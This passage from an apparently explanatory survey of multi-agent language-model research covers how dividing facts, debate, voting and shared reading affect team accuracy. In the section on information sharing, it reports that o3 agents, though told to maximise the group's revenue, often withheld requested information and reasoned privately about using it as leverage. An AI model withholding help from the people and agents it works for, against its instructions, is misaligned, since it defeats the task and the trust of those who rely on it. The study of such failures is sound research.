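Teams scored 5 to 34 points lower when the facts were divided, as the last two columns show. But when every agent had all the facts, teams beat the single agent by 4 to 21 points, because the agents corrected mistakes during the discussion. For GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, this gain was larger than the loss from dividing the facts, so their teams beat the single agent even with divided facts. Comparing a team with one agent that gets a single attempt can therefore understate the loss. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' internal reasoning, which may have made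 the extra rounds more valuable.

Teams lost little when the facts were simple. In a menu-planning task with numerical facts, a team of GPT-5.1 agents scored 95.6, and a single agent with all the facts scored 96.7. When the team's agents instead received partial descriptions of the guests' tastes in ordinary language, the team scored 56.0 and the single agent scored 90.7.

### When the facts arrive and the computation fails

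In HiddenBench, only a few sentences need to reach every agent. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks in which agents must also compute something from the data they exchange. It gave each agent an equal share of the input and graded its 30 tasks by how much communication an efficient solution needs.

| Level | Example | Who must hear from whom | Messages for N agents |
|---|---|---|---|
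| Aggregation | Finding the largest number | One agent collects a result from each of the others | About N |
| Neighbours | Running totals along a list | Each agent needs the result of the one before it | About N |
| Global shuffle | Sorting a list | Any agent may need data from any other | Between N log N and N² |

The researchers tested six team sizes, from 2 to 100 agents, with three models and three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts to everyone and shared files), for a total of 54 configurations and 1,620 runs. The agents decided for themselves what to send and when. On average, 36.9% of agents submitted the correct answer with DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 62.0% on aggregation to 11.7% on global shuffles.

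The next table compares teams running GPT-OSS-120B with one agent that received all the data.

| Team size | Aggregation: one agent / team | Neighbours: one agent / team | Global shuffle: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 90.0% / 62.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 73.3% / 22.0% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 6.0% | 26.7% / 0.0% |

The burden of coordination, which Liu and colleagues blame for the collapse in large teams, is only part of the explanation, because the input grows with the team and the single agent's success rate falls steeply too. The difference between the single agent's success rate and the team's within each cell is a better measure of how much dividing the data hurt performance.

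The agents, whose prompts gave some hints about the task's structure, often communicated in a sensible pattern. Nearly all of them sent their results to agent 0 when they had to find the largest number, and they wrote to almost everyone when they had to sort a list. Liu and colleagues used the logs to classify about 300 runs, of which 153 had succeeded. In 112 runs, an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough other agents. One agent in a team of 100 did so after contacting 28 of the others. In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers, including twelve different values for a single checksum. In 86 runs, an agent had received all the data, according to the log, but still got the answer wrong, for example 619 instead of 620. A run could have more than one of these faults.

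The best way of communicating depended on the model. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts (40.4%, against 31.5% with shared files), while GPT-OSS did best with direct messages (20.3%, against 14.4% with broadcasts). Changing the channel does not help with errors like 619. Ordinary code could do the last step once the data were in one place.

### The same facts in different hands

Silo-Bench uses artificial data, and HiddenBench states its facts in short sentences. *TeamGym* uses contracts, merger agreements, tax rules, company filings, medical records, research papers and software code. It tests eight models on 341 problems from 12 collections. For each problem, it identifies a minimal set of facts that can be moved between agents without changing the problem.

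They began with an accepted answer and marked the passages that supported it. For most collections, a model then confirmed that these passages were enough to establish the answer, and repeated the test with each passage removed in turn. A passage stayed in the set only if removing it left the answer uncertain. GPT-5.5 had to solve every problem at least once with the full set.

The formal definition explains what "enough" means. Let S be a set of facts, Ω(S) all the possible cases that fit those facts, and D\*(q) the best decisions in case q. The facts are sufficient if at least one decision is best in every case that fits them:

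⋂ D\*(q) ≠ ∅, taken over all q in Ω(S).

A set of facts is minimal if one answer is right in every case that fits the facts, and this stops being true when any single fact is removed. One tax problem asks for the payroll tax due on several workers' pay, and one of its facts is that George received $5,012. Without that fact, George could have received other amounts that lead to different taxes, so no single figure is right in every case. Nobody can list all the possible cases, so the checks only approximate the definition. A problem can also have more than one minimal set. For code repair, where many different solutions work, the researchers used a looser test of whether the evidence helped a model produce a working repair.

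The researchers distributed each set in up to five ways. The table shows them for a problem with three facts, A, B and C.

| Distribution | Who starts with what |
|---|---|
| One fact each | Agent 1 has A, agent 2 has B, agent 3 has C |
| Overlapping pairs | Agent 1 has A and B, agent 2 has B and C, agent 3 has C |
| An extra agent | One fact each, plus a fourth agent with none |
| One common fact | Everyone has A, agent 1 also has B, agent 2 also has C |
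| Concentrated | Agent 1 has A and B, agent 2 has C, any others have none |

They combined these distributions with five communication structures.

| Structure | Who writes, and when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin | One agent at a time, in a fixed order | A separate final reader |
| Speaker's choice | One agent at a time, each choosing the next | A separate final reader |
| Simultaneous | All agents in the same round | A separate final reader |
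| Coordinator's choice | A coordinator questions one agent per round | The coordinator |
| Broadcast question | A coordinator asks all agents the same question at once | The coordinator |

In the main comparison, each agent had one fact and a coordinator chose which agents to question. On average, these teams succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than one agent with all the facts. When the agents had to find their facts in source documents, the success rate fell by another 19.9 points. The first drop may include cases where the coordinator asked the wrong agents, agents answered incompletely, or the coordinator failed to combine the answers. The second includes the effect of much longer contexts.

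Part of the loss can come from very short messages. On 53 legal problems with source documents, raising the limit on GPT-5.5's messages from 32 to 128 tokens increased success from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

The best structure depended on who held the facts and which model made the final decision. When Qwen3 agents each had one fact, taking turns beat writing simultaneously if the same model made the final decision, but writing simultaneously did best if GPT-5.5 did. The researchers then edited finished conversations to find out why. Adding a correct conclusion that combined several facts raised success by 14.6 and 17.7 points for two Qwen3 models when they also made the final decision, but by only 5.7 and 8.2 points when GPT-5.5 did. Removing later sentences that relied on an earlier mistake raised success by 1.3 to 7.6 points, though two of the four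 gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Letting agents read one another's messages therefore helped most when the model making the final decision was weak at combining facts.

### When removing messages improved the decision

In *TeamGym*'s tax cases, from a collection called SARA, the final reader did better with fewer messages. *TeamGym* tested two Qwen3 models and GPT-5.5 on 44 cases. One agent was given all but one of the needed facts, another was given the remaining fact, and the other agents had none. The two agents with needed facts didn't have to search for them, and all the agents wrote at the same time.

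The researchers first gave tax documents only to the agents without a needed fact. Success fell from 69.7% to 22.5%, although nothing had changed for the agents that held the needed facts. To check whether messages from the agents without a needed fact caused the drop, the researchers reran only the final decision, with and without those messages, and left the text of every message unchanged.

| What the agents without a needed fact had received | Final reader sees all messages | Final reader sees only messages from agents with needed facts |
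|---|---|---|
| No documents | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| Tax documents | 21.2% | 68.9% |

The final readers lost almost 48 points by reading the extra messages, which an ideal reader would have ignored. Agents with no documents had little to add, and their messages did no measurable harm. Agents with tax documents had plenty to write about, but none of it was needed for the answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of distracting or contradictory statements.

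The researchers could remove the right messages because they knew in advance which agents held the needed facts. A designer usually doesn't know this, but could tell agents to write nothing when their documents contain nothing relevant. That relies on the agents recognising what is relevant, and an agent with one needed fact might also stay silent.

### Facts not sent, not asked for or not used

In Chu and Shen's terms, sufficiency, selection and utilization can each fail while every channel is open. Sometimes an agent doesn't send what another has asked for. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this in a setting where agents lose nothing by sharing. Ten agents hold 100 pieces of information between them and play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what, and agents keep a copy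 of anything they send. Every agent is instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Agents that follow the obvious policy of promptly asking, sending and submitting together complete about 204 tasks.

Yadav and colleagues also ran versions in which code handled one side of the exchange. The table shows the percentage of the 204 tasks that were completed.

| Model | Agents do everything | Code makes the requests | Code answers the requests |
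|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 came close to the maximum when code answered the requests, which shows that its agents could ask for information and finish tasks. But they often failed to send information when asked. In 39.3% of its private reasoning notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, did well when code made the requests but poorly when it had to make them itself and submit the finished tasks.

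The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret because the model answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game, yet completed far fewer tasks when code made the requests. The automatic requests may have changed how its agents behaved. If so, the middle column reflects more than their willingness to share.

A bonus worth a tenth of the reward for a task, given for each piece of information sent, nearly tripled o3's output. Instructing agents to ask for what they need, send what others ask for and submit immediately doubled GPT-5-mini's output. When Yadav and colleagues hid other agents' earnings, public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes, GPT-4.1-mini completed more than twice as many tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer.

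A fact can also stay hidden because the question is too narrow. On 59 finance problems in *TeamGym*, two Qwen3 models did better with a round robin than with a coordinator that chose the speakers. The round robin led by 17.8 points when each agent held one fact, and by 31.4 points when one agent held all but one of the facts. The coordinator had questioned almost every agent it needed to, but it often asked the agent with the most facts about only some of them. Replacing each question with "It is your turn to contribute" eliminated the extra loss from concentrating the facts in one agent. Keeping the question but listing the topics on which the agent had evidence, and telling it to report on each, removed more than half of that extra loss.

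The advice to ask first is less reliable when the asking agent doesn't know what evidence exists. The coordinator in the finance problems was in this position, so a precise question could exclude something important. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, by contrast, the second agent knew exactly which error code it needed.

Facts can also reach every agent and have no effect. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and sorted the faults into six categories: reasoning, communication, group decisions, recovery from errors, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. A small OpenAI model did most of the labelling, and its broad labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 200 debates.

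Failures of recovery appeared in 94.9% of the debates that ended wrong, which is expected because such a debate has almost by definition failed to recover. Comparing these debates with 500 that ended correctly is more informative. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, and errors in using tools or evidence were also about equally common. But agents kept to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones, and premature agreement was also much more common in the failed debates. Across all the debates, a correct minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of cases and succeeded in 5.8%.

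### Training agents to share

*TeamGym* also tested whether training can reduce these losses. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high reward. The only reward was GPT-5.5's grade of each team's final decision, so the agents got no direct credit for sharing facts. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

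In the first experiment, a coordinator questioned agents that held parts of a contract, and the researchers trained the coordinator and the agents together. The average grade on 36 contract problems rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. The share of problems in which the coordinator questioned every agent rose from 80.6% to 100%, and its questions after training were about 12 words long. The researchers had used the same 36 problems to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

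Training the agents first and the coordinator second produced a similar grade, 23.3%, but very different behaviour. The coordinator's questions averaged 48 words, its first question usually repeated the task, and it questioned all the agents in only two thirds of the problems. So a higher grade didn't depend on one particular way of asking questions.

The coordinator's trained habits carried over to new material, but grades barely improved. On 26 problems about merger agreements, the jointly trained coordinator questioned every agent in all 26, up from 20 before training, while the average grade rose from 5.1% to 5.6%.

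The second experiment had no coordinator. Each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and made the decision. The researchers trained on finance problems, including some annual-report problems for two or three agents, and then tested on new annual-report problems for four. The average grade rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. In the run they examined most closely, the share of discussions in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

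To find where the improvement came from, they swapped conversations and decision-makers on 40 problems from the validation set. The untrained model's grade rose from 50.0% to 56.6% when it decided from a trained team's conversation. The trained model scored 49.4% with an untrained team's conversation, so training had mainly improved the discussion. On the new four-agent problems, however, the share of needed facts that appeared in the conversation stayed at 63.1%, even though more agents spoke and more discussions reached a decision.

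### What an access list can repair

An access list can connect an agent that has a fact with one that needs it, and let the first agent see the second one's question before writing. It can also keep out messages that add nothing, as in the tax cases. Doing this requires some knowledge of which agent has which facts. In 29 of *TeamGym*'s problems about lawsuits, the coordinator saw a short description of what each agent's evidence was about. When the researchers attached the same descriptions to the wrong agents, the success rate fell from 24.1% to zero. All the needed facts came up in every conversation with the correct descriptions, but in only 18 of the 29 with the wrong ones.

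An access list can't restore a fact that the writer left out of a message. If the material is short enough, code can copy the original facts into the reader's context, as in the HiddenBench test. Otherwise the designer has to change what agents write, for instance by making them report evidence before making recommendations or by allowing longer messages.

More channels also can't supply a fact that no agent has. Pitre and colleagues tested debating agents on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

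The record of a failed run can show what to fix. If the agent that held the fact never wrote it down, the instructions or the message limit need to change. If the fact is in a message that the deciding agent didn't receive, the access list needs to change. If the deciding agent had the fact and still answered incorrectly, it may need fewer irrelevant messages, a stronger model, or code to do the calculation.

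## When all agents have the same facts: keeping first answers independent

When every agent starts with all the facts, messages can still help because one agent may spot another's mistake, as in Wang and colleagues' planning task. But messages can also spread a mistake to agents that would have avoided it. The designer has to decide whether agents write their first answers before or after reading one another's. The argument for writing them before is based on the arithmetic of voting.

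### What a vote adds

Suppose five agents answer a question with two possible answers. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one agent's error doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. The majority is right whenever at least three agents are right.

| Agents that are right | Possible combinations | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.7³ × 0.3² = 3.09% | 30.9% |
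| 4 | 5 | 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 7.20% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.7⁵ = 16.81% | 16.8% |

If five agents answer independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With three such agents the figure is 78.4%, and with eleven it is 92.2%. Majority voting lowers accuracy when agents are usually wrong. If each of the five is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

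With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as independent agents are added, provided each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other. This guarantee is of little use for small teams because it requires more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the next most likely one. With four answers and a lead of ten percentage points, that means more than 400 agents. Small teams can still gain from voting, but the designer has to calculate or measure how much.

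### How many voters a correlated group is worth

All these figures assume independent errors. The correlation r between two agents' errors is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the agents are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. Score each agent 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let v be the variance of one agent's score. The average score of n independent agents has variance v/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger:

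v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The effective number of voters is the number of independent agents whose average would vary just as much, which is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five voters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 (5/3) independent voters. Adding agents doesn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

| Correlation | 3 agents | 5 agents | 20 agents | Upper limit |
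|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.35 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Huang and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.35 between agents on different models. At that correlation, five agents are equivalent to 2.1 independent voters. All-to-all debate raised the correlation by 0.12, which reduces the equivalent to 1.7 voters.

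The effective number doesn't determine the accuracy of the vote, which also depends on how the errors coincide. In one case, all five agents give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half, so their correlation is 0.5. The majority is right 70% of the time on the first half and 83.7% on the second, or 76.8% overall. Other patterns with the same correlation give different accuracies.

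### Errors that agents share before any contact

Agents can share errors without reading each other's output, because copies of one model have learned the same misconceptions and some questions are hard for every model. Agents can also pick up errors by reading one another, and an access list can prevent only these errors.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how correlated models' answers are before the models communicate, using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints, and the models had to infer which one from a record of the first two rounds. The researchers sampled each model repeatedly for 250 games and looked at players who had received a hint, because only they had revealed anything about their convention.

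| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of it still failed together more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other three sampled copies all did so too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. The stronger model made far fewer scattered errors, but most of the errors that remained were shared by all its copies.

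Beaumaster and Schrater define the effective number differently, as the number of independent agents of equal accuracy that would all fail together as often as the actual group does. By that measure, three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to 1.11 independent agents. At maximum reasoning effort, the model used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but three copies were equivalent to 1.10.

Mixing models helped a little. In teams of three different Claude models, all three members misread the same player 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed teams' members were less accurate on average. Most of the shared errors came from players who were hard for any model to read, and changing the models doesn't remove those errors.

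The same paper looks separately at shared training and shared information among human forecasters. In a large tournament, forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Teammates, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. The organisers may not have assigned people to teams at random, so the difference could have another cause.

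### Why debate may add nothing to the vote

Debate among language models usually ends with a vote, so a debating team may beat a single agent merely because it votes. Choi and colleagues built a model of debate to separate the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of voting.

In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 7/10. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts and then draws an answer, but the overall chance is the same.) In each round, the agent reads its own and its colleagues' latest answers and adds one to an answer's count each time it appears.

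Take five identical agents with counts of 7 and 3. On average, 3.5 of their five answers are right, so the expected belief in the right answer after one round is

(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.7,

exactly what it was before. A particular debate can still go either way. If all five answers are right, each agent's belief rises to 12/15, or 80%, and if only two are right, it falls to 9/15, or 60%.

The general proof has the same form. Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer, A the sum of its counts and m the number of answers it reads. Its count for the right answer is pA. The expected number of right answers among those it reads is m times the average belief of the agents that wrote them. If that average is also p, the expected new belief is

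(pA + pm) / (A + m) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale: whatever has happened so far, its expected next value is its current value.

The proof assumes that the agents being read have, on average, the same belief as the agent reading them. This is true when identical agents all read one another. When a weak agent reads stronger ones, the assumption fails and the weak agent's expected belief rises. For mixed teams, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about a measure of the whole group's belief.

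The theorem is about individual beliefs, but the team's answer after a debate comes from another vote. In the example, the vote is right 83.7% of the time before the debate and 82.6% after one round. Accuracy falls because the debate gives all five agents the same new belief, and a vote loses more accuracy when that belief drops to 60% than it gains when it rises to 80%. If the agents hold their initial beliefs more loosely, with counts of 0.7 and 0.3, the vote after one round is right only 78.0% of the time.

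The model's most questionable assumption is that agents only count answers. It leaves out agents that check other agents' working and recognise the correct solution, even though such checking is the usual reason for holding a debate.

Choi and colleagues also ran real debates on seven sets of questions, with five agents on each of two small models. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
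|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The vote's lead over debate was uneven. With Qwen, it came entirely from two sets of arithmetic questions. On one of them, the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other five sets, two rounds of debate did about one point better than the vote. With Llama, the vote led on those five sets too, by a little over one point.

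The researchers then tried to make the debate favour right answers. When agents that had answered correctly kept that answer permanently, Qwen's average score rose to between 82% and 84%, but this requires knowing the right answer in advance. A practical version let agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. It raised the score for two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, no better than the vote without debate.

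### When debate can beat the vote

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change two of the theorem's conditions. They let agents attach a confidence score to each answer, and they start the debate from a more varied set of answers.

Agents can use confidence to give some answers more weight than others. In the example with counts of 7 and 3, suppose each right answer adds 0.8 to its count and each wrong answer adds 0.4. The expected belief after one round then rises from 70% to 73%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief rises whenever confident answers are more often right than hesitant ones. If the wrong answers are the confident ones, so that the two weights are swapped, it falls to 67%. Confidence scores therefore help only if they track accuracy, and language models often express high confidence in wrong answers.

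To make the first answers more varied, the researchers sampled ten answers and picked five that included as many different ones as possible. The chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. But this selection can reduce the right answer's majority. If seven of the ten answers are "12:15", which is right, two are "12:05" and one is "12:25", the selected five contain at most three copies of "12:15". Variety helps only if the agents can recognise a right answer when they see it. The paper's proof that a varied start helps assumes that debates with more distinct answers succeed at least as often as those with fewer.

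The researchers trained both models by reinforcement learning to report accurate confidence and to use other agents' scores. Five agents then debated for five rounds. The table compares a plain vote, debate with only the varied start, and debate with both changes.

| Questions | Qwen: vote / varied start / both | Llama: vote / varied start / both |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8% / 92.0% / 93.2% | 87.0% / 86.3% / 89.0% |
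| CommonsenseQA | 80.8% / 83.6% / 82.8% | 71.8% / 72.1% / 75.2% |
| HellaSwag | 76.2% / 77.9% / 78.1% | 68.6% / 70.1% / 68.8% |
| MMLU | 76.4% / 74.3% / 76.9% | 71.1% / 68.7% / 71.3% |
| GPQA | 33.5% / 33.4% / 36.1% | 29.0% / 32.1% / 35.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.0% / 88.4% / 89.0% | 83.2% / 87.7% / 85.4% |

Debate with both changes beat the vote in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. Without training, debate with the varied start scored more than two points below the vote on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Confidence doesn't explain the whole gain either, since agents that had learned to choose the best answer without confidence scores reached 35.3% with Qwen and 35.0% with Llama on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

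Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare the neutrality theorem with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat the vote. Hu and colleagues assume that at least one first answer fits the truth better than any alternative, and that agents treat one another's answers as evidence about a common underlying idea. The two theorems are compatible because agents that only count answers gain nothing on average from debate, while agents that can tell a good answer from a bad one do gain.

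None of this favours reading before answering. In Zhu and colleagues' debates, as in Choi and colleagues', every agent writes its first answer alone.

### Reading colleagues' reports before voting

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents read what the others wrote before they vote. The agents had to find what caused a failure in their own team's work. In the largest test, twelve agents acted as a trading firm, and the researchers planted one fault per session, such as an analyst inventing a corporate scandal. Each agent could blame any of 15 components.

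Every agent first wrote a report on its own conduct, what it had observed about the others, and which agents it suspected. In one condition, it then voted after seeing only its own report. In another, it read a summary of everyone's reports before voting. For the trading firm and for Who&When, a collection of shorter failure records, both conditions used the same saved sessions and the same reports, so they differed only in what the agents read before voting. For the third team, a simulated rehabilitation clinic, the researchers ran each condition separately.

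| Team | Model | Unanimous votes: own report only → all reports | Change in the team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% → 55% | −49.0 points |
| Trading firm | GPT-OSS 120B | 0% → 43% | −49.0 points |
| Trading firm | GPT-OSS 20B | 4% → 30% | −12.7 points |
| Clinic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% → 69% | −5.3 points |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 120B | 10% → 62% | −2.0 points |
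| Clinic | GPT-OSS 20B | 31% → 79% | +1.3 points |
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27% → 57% | +2.5 points |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 23% → 69% | +1.7 points |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36% → 73% | −3.3 points |

The share of unanimous sessions rose in all nine cases, from a range of 0–39% to 30–79%. Only the trading firm's accuracy changed by more than chance could explain. It fell sharply, from 85.3% to 36.3% with DeepSeek.

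In the trading sessions, a data feed reported financial results from the future. This was harmless, but many agents mentioned it in their reports. An agent voting alone usually blamed the component with the problem it considered most serious, which was often the real culprit. After reading that most other agents had flagged the analyst that used the feed, it added that analyst to its vote. Most votes still included the real culprit, but the innocent analyst now appeared in as many.

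When the agents questioned one another after reading the reports, much of their agreement disappeared, but accuracy did not return to its original level. With DeepSeek, the trading firm reached 66.7% accuracy, almost 19 percentage points lower than when agents voted after seeing only their own reports.

When agents read each other's answers, their individual votes can become more accurate without improving the team's accuracy much. On Who&When, the share of individual GPT-OSS 120B votes that named exactly the right culprit rose from 20% to 36%, but the team's accuracy barely changed because the votes were no longer independent.

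### Separating the effect of reading from the effect of more thinking

In a debate, agents read each other's answers and also get more rounds in which to think. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects by comparing debate with a condition called reflection, in which each agent sees only its own answers. In both conditions, three copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers for three rounds. The researchers used 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgement and safety, and scored accuracy on those that had a reference answer.

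| Model | Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote | Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

Accuracy improved slightly, and Llama's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Unanimous errors increased for every model. A developer who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore accept more wrong answers after a debate than after separate reflection.

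A longer run covered 600 questions over twelve rounds. On questions where the first answers had differed, three debating agents ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 or more. Three reflecting agents were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. By the end of the run, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups.

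Most of the agreement came from the minority agent switching to the initial majority's answer. When a group started with a 2–1 split and became unanimous within three rounds, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. A vote at the start would have given the same answer in those cases.

Batra and colleagues also had agents answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this stage, compared with 22.3% in reflection. In much of their later reasoning, these agents were therefore defending a choice they had already made. That choice may still be good, since they had just read the others' arguments, but the written reasoning is weak evidence that they checked it separately.

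### When agents see only what others chose

Agents in a debate can judge one another's arguments, but those in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) saw only running totals of earlier choices. The study adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants could see how many times earlier users had downloaded each song.

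Each agent looked at 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. In another 16 groups of 720, agents chose one at a time and saw how many recommendations each song already had. In eight of these groups the songs appeared in random order (weak influence), and in the other eight the most popular came first (strong influence).

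The researchers measured how much each group's recommendations differed from those of the agents that chose alone. On average, the difference was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence.

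People's early mistakes also tended to fade. In 15 of the 16 human groups, choices matched independent taste better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The models showed no consistent improvement, and under strong influence their average change was close to zero.

Hashemi and colleagues treat the comparison with people as qualitative, because the people listened to music and chose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics and always tried four. More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as far from it. Today's strongest models may therefore do better, although herding less didn't guarantee that a group corrected itself.

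### How much agents would have converged anyway

Agents can become more alike even when they never see each other's replies. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) paired every group discussion with a solo run, in which the same agents went through the same ten rounds but saw only their own earlier replies. Each run had 25 agents with assigned occupations and opinions, all using the same model, which was one of three small ones. The topic was abortion, climate policy, immigration or the direction of politics, so there was no right answer to converge on. A separate model scored each reply from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and the researchers tracked the variance of the scores.

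The groups ended with less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs. But the solo agents' variance also fell, by 44% on average, compared with 86% for groups in which every agent read every other agent. About half of the convergence in those groups would therefore have happened without any reading. Someone comparing only the first and last rounds would have attributed all of it to the discussion.

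In 53 of the 108 runs, all the group's agents that still had an opinion ended on the same side, although the two sides had started out equal. Solo agents became more moderate on average, while group members became more extreme.

Between 62% and 69% of the groups' total fall in variance had happened by the second round, when agents had read one another once. Part of that early fall may come from a change in the prompts, because only the first-round instructions told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. Three sets of prompts designed to preserve disagreement kept more variance in most runs, but they mostly delayed convergence by about one round.

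### Answer alone, then share

These experiments support having every agent write its first answer with an empty access list, and having code save those answers before the agents read one another's. Fadel and colleagues recommend this order and suggest treating later rounds as arguments, not as new votes. If two of three agents agree at first and all three agree after a debate, the saved 2–1 split better shows how much independent support the answer has.

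Keeping first answers independent needn't slow the team down, since agents that don't read each other's answers can all write at the same time. It does rule out the turn-taking that Motger and colleagues found in many debate designs. How many other agents' answers each agent reads afterwards is a separate choice.

The main cost is paying for several answers when one might do, and strong models gain little from the extra answers when their errors are correlated. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time. If errors were independent, the majority of five such agents would almost never be wrong. If the agents give the same answer on half of the questions, as in the earlier example, the majority is still wrong about 0.5% of the time. The team then pays five times as much to avoid one error in 200 questions. The money may be better spent on a different model or a new source of information.

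Yoa and colleagues reduce token use by having one agent answer first and consulting others only if the model assigned low probabilities to the tokens in that answer. Their method used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. However, it doesn't consult other agents when the first is confident in a wrong answer, and the errors that copies of Opus 5.5 shared in Hanabi were mostly ones the model made consistently.

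Isolation is also wasteful when one subtask depends on another. For example, an agent that turns an algorithm into code needs to read that algorithm rather than devise its own.

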